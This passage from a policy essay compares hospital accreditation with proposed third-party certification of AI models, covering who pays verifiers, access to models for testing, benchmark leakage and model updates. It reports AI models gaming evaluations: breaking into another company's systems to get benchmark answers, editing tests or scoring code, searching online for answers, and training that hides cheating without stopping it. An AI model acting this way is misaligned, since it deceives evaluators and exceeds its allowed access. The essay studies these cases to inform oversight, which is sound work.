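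The study compares hospitals that pay their inspectors with hospitals inspected by the state, so it can't show whether inspection itself is worth having. If payment had made accreditors dangerously lenient, one might expect more deaths at accredited hospitals, but there were no more. However, hospitals chose their type of inspector, and the two groups were very different. Of the state-inspected hospitals, 93 per cent had fewer than 100 beds and none was a major teaching hospital.

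The surgeon Carlos Pellegrini made the Joint Commission's case against the study in *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus* (2019), a column for the American College of Surgeons. His main objection was that large hospitals treat the sickest patients, and billing data don't record how severe an illness is. Small hospitals also rarely perform four of the six operations, so the surgical comparison depended mostly on hip replacements. These are fair criticisms, and they mean the study may have underestimated accredited hospitals. Lam and colleagues expected the opposite error, because richer hospitals are more likely to seek accreditation and may give better care anyway.

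Pellegrini then applied the differences in medical deaths and readmissions to more than three million patients and calculated 12,000 fewer deaths and 24,000 fewer readmissions. The multiplication is right, but Pellegrini assumed that accreditation caused the differences, after arguing that the two groups cannot be validly compared.

Other research is more favourable to accreditation. The Joint Commission reviewed 170 studies that included a statistical analysis and counted 135 as favourable and four as negative, though it was reviewing its own product's value. A more independent review from 2021, *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, found 24 studies of patients' outcomes, of which 15 reported a benefit, five reported no benefit, and none found harm overall. The studies that found lower mortality all concerned the Joint Commission or a Danish scheme, and several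 of them compared hospitals that met more of the standards with hospitals that met fewer. These comparisons suggest that inspectors can tell better hospitals from worse ones, which is useful to patients even if inspection didn't improve the hospitals.

*Hospital Performance Trends on National Quality Measures* (Schmaltz, Williams and colleagues, 2011) compared accredited and unaccredited hospitals on 16 measures of whether patients received recommended care. Several of its authors worked for the Joint Commission. Lam and colleagues describe the accredited hospitals' advantage in that study as marginal. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare*, a 2024 evaluation that followed hospitals over time, found no significant gains in effectiveness or safety and a possible rise in deaths.

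Deaths fell during Joint Commission inspection weeks, which is better evidence that inspectors affect care, but the effect soon faded. Overall, accreditation probably identifies some real differences between hospitals and improves care a little. There is no good evidence that paying for the inspection harms patients, but no study of American hospitals described here separated the effect of payment from other differences between hospitals that choose to pay and those that don't.

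### The Joint Commission's certificate for AI

In June 2026 the Joint Commission introduced a certificate for the responsible use of AI in health care. It assesses a hospital's governance and does not validate any AI product.

Suppose a certified hospital uses software that warns doctors when a patient may be developing sepsis. The hospital has shown an outside body that it has arrangements for overseeing such tools, but not that the software detects sepsis or that doctors respond to the warnings. The company that sells the software has shown that body nothing, and would mislead buyers if it advertised its product as certified on the grounds that certified hospitals use it.

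Good oversight could still protect patients, since a tool that did well on a benchmark may fail at a hospital with different patients, and a hospital that monitors its tools can notice this and switch the tool off. But Lam and colleagues thought inspectors in ordinary accreditation might have concentrated more on structures and procedures than on what happens to patients, and that weakness applies here too. CMS also checks accreditors only on the programmes it has approved for Medicare. The AI certificate isn't one of them, so no state team will inspect its holders a second time to see what the Joint Commission missed.

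### Who should choose and pay an AI verifier?

The FRONTIER Act would let developers choose among competing licensed verifiers and pay them. The record of hospital accreditation offers some support for this arrangement. Private accreditors do thousands of inspections that states don't have the staff to do, and Lam and colleagues found no sign that patients died as a result. Private verifiers could also hire specialists whom a government salary would not attract.

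The risk that developers will choose the most lenient verifier is probably greater in AI than in health care. The Joint Commission accredits nearly 3,000 hospitals, so it loses about 0.03 per cent of them when one leaves. An AI verifier with four clients would lose a quarter of them. The accreditors' miss rates may therefore be lower than those of a verifier that depends on keeping every client.

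The government could revoke a bad verifier's licence, but it would first have to tell a bad verifier from an unlucky one. CMS doesn't report a miss rate based on fewer than five re-inspections, because it considers such a small sample statistically invalid. A verifier that certified four models a year would fall below that minimum every year, even if the government re-tested them all. The government could add cases by planting flaws in models and sending them to each verifier. It would then know the right answer, which the state teams did not when they disagreed with an accreditor.

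Changing who pays is the more direct remedy. In a field experiment in India, Duflo and colleagues (2013) found that pollution auditors reported more truthfully when they were randomly assigned to factories and paid from a central fund. AI developers could pay into such a fund in proportion to their revenue and have no say in who tests their models. Verifiers would still compete for licences, but no longer to please developers. Random assignment may send a biology specialist to a model whose main danger is cyberattack, so the draw would have to be limited to verifiers qualified for the task.

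Hassabis's standards body would avoid the problem of choice in another way. If there is only one body and every developer has to fund it, no developer can threaten to leave. The money would also pay for the expensive staff and computers needed for testing. Pressure would more likely come through the board. CMS notes that accreditors' board members frequently hold senior posts at hospitals the accreditor inspects. AI executives on such a board would have little reason to excuse a rival's dangerous model, but they might all prefer tests that their own models already pass and a start-up can't afford. A majority of outside board members would help, as would government re-tests whose results the body could not veto.

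Government testers have no customers to lose, which can help them find problems that accreditors miss. The state teams found serious problems at nearly half of the hospitals that accreditors had inspected only weeks earlier. But the teams could do this only while CMS funded the checks and treated them as a priority. CMS suspended the second inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and they were still suspended when it published the 2026 rule. It did not publish its report to Congress on the 2021 fiscal year until 2025. An AI testing centre with the same delays would be reporting on models that were no longer in use. The Commerce Department's centre already has a small budget, and its staff have reportedly been asked to brief the White House informally, which suggests that a government tester can face political pressure instead of commercial pressure.

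### When the tester needs permission

A government tester also needs access to the model. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. The *Financial Times* reported that the company had declined to submit the model to the UK's AISI for pre-release testing, although it gave comparable American organisations access (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). The newspaper's reporters described it as the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, and Anthropic gave no public explanation (The Next Web, *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*).

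AISI could not easily make up for this by testing the public version. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes two versions of one model. Fable 5.1, which anyone can use, has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain dangerous tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, and only approved partners can use it. A tester needs Mythos 5.1 to find out what the model could do for an attacker who got past the safeguards.

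Later in September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that AISI would not get new models from OpenAI either. British officials feared that the most capable models would be reviewed only in Washington, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). On 12 October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that pre-release access would continue after a White House hold, according to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026). So the institute may have needed the American government's consent as well as the company's.

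In August, a few weeks before the release, AISI published its account of how Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. There is no evidence that Anthropic withheld the next model in response. But an evaluator that can lose access has some of the same reasons to be lenient as an accreditor that can lose a client, even if the evaluator takes no fee.

Health care regulators penalize withholding evidence. For example, nursing homes that send no payroll records get a one-star staffing rating. Britain could similarly require a pre-release test for any AI model sold to its public services, so a developer that refused would lose those sales. The threat would be weaker than Medicare's, because the British government is a small customer for an American AI company, while few American hospitals could survive without Medicare patients.

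## Where does the comparison with health care break down?

Upcoding in hospitals grew over several years. Somebody had to notice which diagnoses paid more, teach the coders to use them and get doctors to go along. An AI developer can respond to a measure much faster, because it can train a model on the measure itself or something close to it. That makes gaming easier, but some other differences between hospitals and AI models make it harder.

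### Does anything stand between the test and the model?

*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, summer 2026) argues that "nothing stands between evaluation and the model's adaptation to game it". In a hospital or a school, a person has to understand the measure, think of a way to exploit it and then do so. People often miss obvious tricks or refuse to use them. A benchmark, by contrast, can feed straight into the reward that training maximises, and training reinforces any trick that raises the reward. Gasser and colleagues conclude that every test will decay and that better tests only delay this. They want oversight bodies to keep checking whether their tests still track the intended risks, to use several measures instead of one combined score, and to let each test expire unless someone revalidates it.

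Most models do not learn from a test while they are taking it. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the computation a model does to answer a query usually leaves the system unchanged. Some newer systems do update their weights or write to a lasting memory as they work, but an evaluator with control of the system could restore a saved copy before each task.

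So a test usually changes a model only if its questions or scores end up in later training, and developers differ greatly in how well they prevent that. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four base models, which have learned from large amounts of text but have had no further training. Each model received a few solved questions and a new one, and could keep writing after its answer. Some then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96 per cent of the programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark, including a typing error in one of them.

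When the researchers marked every leaked question wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell by 16.6 points, which moved it from first to last among the four models. Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base lost only 1.3 points. The penalty is harsh because a model might have solved many of the leaked questions unaided, but the method also misses questions that a model memorised and didn't write out. Even so, the gap between the two models suggests that leakage on ERNIE's scale is avoidable. Developers can, for example, screen their training data; *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes checking 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 benchmark items for copied passages and close paraphrases.

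Sometimes little separates an AI developer from the benchmark that tests its models. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and used it to advertise its o3 model in late 2024. Branford and Kraft write that OpenAI and Epoch AI, which built the benchmark, kept their partnership secret until then and had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems.

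Gasser and colleagues are right about the speed. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* cites an audit of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. In 23 per cent of its attempts, the model stated rules that appeared only in the hidden grading tests as if they were part of its instructions, which its predecessor never did. When the auditors edited a task to contradict one of these rules, K3.1 still followed the old rule, so it was probably not just guessing well.

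Keeping the questions private doesn't stop all adaptation either, because a developer can learn from its scores. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which developers could not see how a benchmark weighted different abilities, but adjusted their guesses after each result. Private tests narrowed the gap between scores and user satisfaction on most benchmarks and widened it on a few. The simulation can't show how real companies behave, but it suggests why a certifier should limit the detail it reports to developers.

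Training a model directly on a benchmark makes gaming easier and faster than in a hospital. But people still decide what goes into the training data, and a regulator can question them and fine their employer.

### When the model games the test itself

Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test was over. Gasser and colleagues warn that an AI developer could do the same, and that a model can also learn to game a test without anyone telling it to. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that in July 2026, its models broke into another company's systems during testing to obtain a benchmark's answers. According to The Decoder, OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

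Several evaluators have reported less dramatic cases. NIST notes that METR saw models raise their scores by changing the tests or the scoring code, and that Scale AI caught models searching the internet for the answers.

Hospital staff can also game a measure against their managers' wishes. For instance, a dispatcher might shorten a recorded response time to avoid a reprimand. But the hospital can dismiss the dispatcher, and fear of dismissal may deter further gaming. A fine does not deter a model in this way, so it works only if the developer finds the behaviour and trains it away. Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning showed that training can remove the signs of cheating without stopping it.

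A developer usually wants to know when its model cheats, because it uses test results to decide what to build next. Its interests are therefore closer to the evaluator's than those of a nursing home, which benefits from every fall it doesn't report. Once a high score brings a certificate, though, the developer has less reason to look closely at a good result.

A second party that can cheat makes gaming more likely. It also makes a gamed test harder to interpret, because the developer may have been honest. A certifier that treats every gamed test as fraud would discourage developers from reporting the gaming they find.

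### The same cases for every model

Much of the gaming in health care exploited differences between hospitals' patients. Regulators have to adjust for these differences, and the adjustment can matter more than the raw result. *Treated, hospital-onset Clostridiodes difficile infection* compared hospitals' rates of a gut infection that patients catch during their stay. Of the 50 hospitals in the worst quarter on raw rates, only 19 stayed there after a detailed risk adjustment, and two moved to the best quarter. The method of counting deaths can also reorder hospitals. In *Comparing hospital mortality*, two methods for deaths within 30 days of a hip fracture produced rankings with a correlation of only 0.49.

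In a fixed test, every model gets the same tasks, so a developer can't make its result look better by describing the tasks as harder than they were, as a hospital can by upcoding its patients as sicker than they were. An evaluator can also copy a model, run it on one task a thousand times, change a single detail and run it again, whereas nobody can compare two hospitals by having both treat the same patient in the same condition.

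Some of the remaining differences in scores come from the harness, here the software that gives an agent tools and manages its progress through a task, rather than from the model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 per cent on a set of programming tasks with a standard harness and 55.4 per cent with Anthropic's own. The effect on rankings varies by benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely model rankings agreed across harnesses, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. It found 0.85 on one benchmark and 0.15 on another, though the second figure is very uncertain. An evaluator can test every model with several harnesses, but it cannot choose which patients a hospital treats.

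A model may also do well because its developer trained it on similar tasks. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) proposes giving every model some training on the task before scoring it, so that earlier practice counts for less. A regulator could not give every hospital the same extra year of practice at heart surgery before comparing them. However, an evaluator would need the developer's permission to train a commercial model.

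Repeated runs of a model don't always give the same answer. *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) reports that grouping requests differently changed the substance of 11 to 21 per cent of an unchanged model's open-ended responses. An evaluator can measure this variation by running each task many times, and so is still far better off than a health care regulator who has only one year of data on deaths.

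Unlike a hospital, which can't practise on next year's patients, an AI developer can rehearse a test as often as the certifier can run it. Repeating the test makes gaming harder only if the certifier's cases differ from the ones the developer has rehearsed.

### A handful of companies to inspect

There are so few frontier developers that outsiders can examine each one closely. After the July break-in, two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, worked unpaid at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days to reach their own understanding of what the models had done. Their inquiry did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies. Similar visits to all 4,272 of Medicare's hospitals would take three people about 70 years.

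The small number of companies also makes it hard for a certifier to stay independent. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, note that auditors in other industries often treat a client as a threat to their independence once it supplies 10 or 15 per cent of their annual fees. If all clients paid the same, an auditor would need at least seven to stay within the higher limit and ten to stay within the lower one. There may be too few frontier developers to give every auditor that many clients. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors could take on other kinds of work, or that AI may need a higher limit. Many of the experts an auditor would want to hire also own shares in the companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in a company they audit, and would require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs.

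Gaming is therefore harder to hide from a determined inspector, but a developer has more power over an inspector that depends on it.

### A certificate for last month's model

Most of a hospital's building and staff will still be there when an accreditor returns after three years, but an AI company may replace its best model within months and adjust the current one in between. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each certificate name the model version and safety settings it covers, and that it lapse or drop to a lower level when those change materially. There is no agreement yet on how large a change must be to count as material.

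*In-Cell Learning* (2026) makes the same point from the developer's side. Benchmark reports, safety reviews and outside approvals all apply to one fixed file, so a developer that updates the file loses them. The paper argues that this loss, rather than the computing required, is the main drawback of letting a model keep learning after release.

Medical device regulators have tried to avoid repeating the whole approval each time a device changes. The US Food and Drug Administration lets a manufacturer specify in advance what it will change and how it will check the changes, and Gasser and colleagues present this as a model for AI oversight. The EU's AI Act has a similar exemption for changes that a provider has declared beforehand. Both depend on an update staying within its declared limits.

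Usama and Qadir tested whether updates to a model affect only the decisions they are meant to affect. They compared models' decisions before and after different kinds of further training, mostly on multiple-choice questions in 11 subjects. With a common and inexpensive method of fine-tuning, only about 7 to 36 per cent of the decisions that changed fell within the subject or policy the update targeted. One medical update changed 9.9 per cent of the answers outside medicine. Accuracy on those subjects rose by 1.1 points, so an evaluator who looked only at the average score would have seen a small improvement and missed how many answers had changed.

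They also found that training the new version to reproduce the old one's decisions on a sample of ordinary prompts cut the unintended changes from fine-tuning to between a third and a seventh of their previous level. A few hundred to a few thousand examples were then enough to certify that no more than 5 per cent of decisions outside the declared area had changed. But the method did not work for open-ended chat, where no update passed, and it does not test whether the changes inside the declared area are safe.

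Benchmarks age quickly too. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) judged in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* that 29 of 60 benchmarks could no longer reliably separate the best models. This was true of 43 per cent of those less than two years old, so an expiry date several years away would come too late for many tests. Private benchmarks fared no better than public ones, although the study included only four private ones. Benchmarks with more questions held up better.

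The speed at which AI systems change makes gaming easier. It can also make a certification misleading without any gaming, because a developer can honestly pass a test with one version and then sell another that would have failed.

### Harms that are too rare to count

Researchers could detect the small drop in deaths during the Joint Commission's inspections because hospitals admit millions of patients and Medicare records who dies. Researchers also compared deaths to test the Premier bonuses and found no benefit. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) says that, of the sectors it compares, health care has the most developed means of attributing outcomes to their causes.

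Those means are far from perfect. A review of earlier studies, *What is the empirical evidence that hospitals with higher-risk adjusted mortality rates provide poorer quality care?*, found that some linked higher death rates to worse care, some to better care and some to neither. But a regulator that distrusts a hospital's paperwork can at least look at what happened to the patients.

AI evaluators often have no such record. *Position* (2026) reports that even in medicine, the main benchmarks until recently were sets of multiple-choice questions, many from medical exams, that did not measure whether treatment helped anyone. Gasser and colleagues cite a March 2026 NIST report that found that monitoring of AI systems after release is still less developed than testing before release.

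Better monitoring would not solve the problem for the gravest harms, which are very rare or have never happened. If an evaluator runs 3,000 independent test conversations without a disaster, it can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about one in 1,000. To show that the rate is below one in 100 million, it would need about 300 million conversations, all representative of real use. If nobody uses a certified model to make a biological weapon in the year after certification, the certificate may have worked, or it may have been worthless and nobody tried. Events are much less likely to expose a developer that games such a test than a hospital that hides its deaths.

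A certifier could count the victims of more common harms, such as fraud or bad medical advice, but would still have to connect each case to a model. A hospital will record that a patient took the wrong dose of a drug, but the hospital may not note that a chatbot recommended it.
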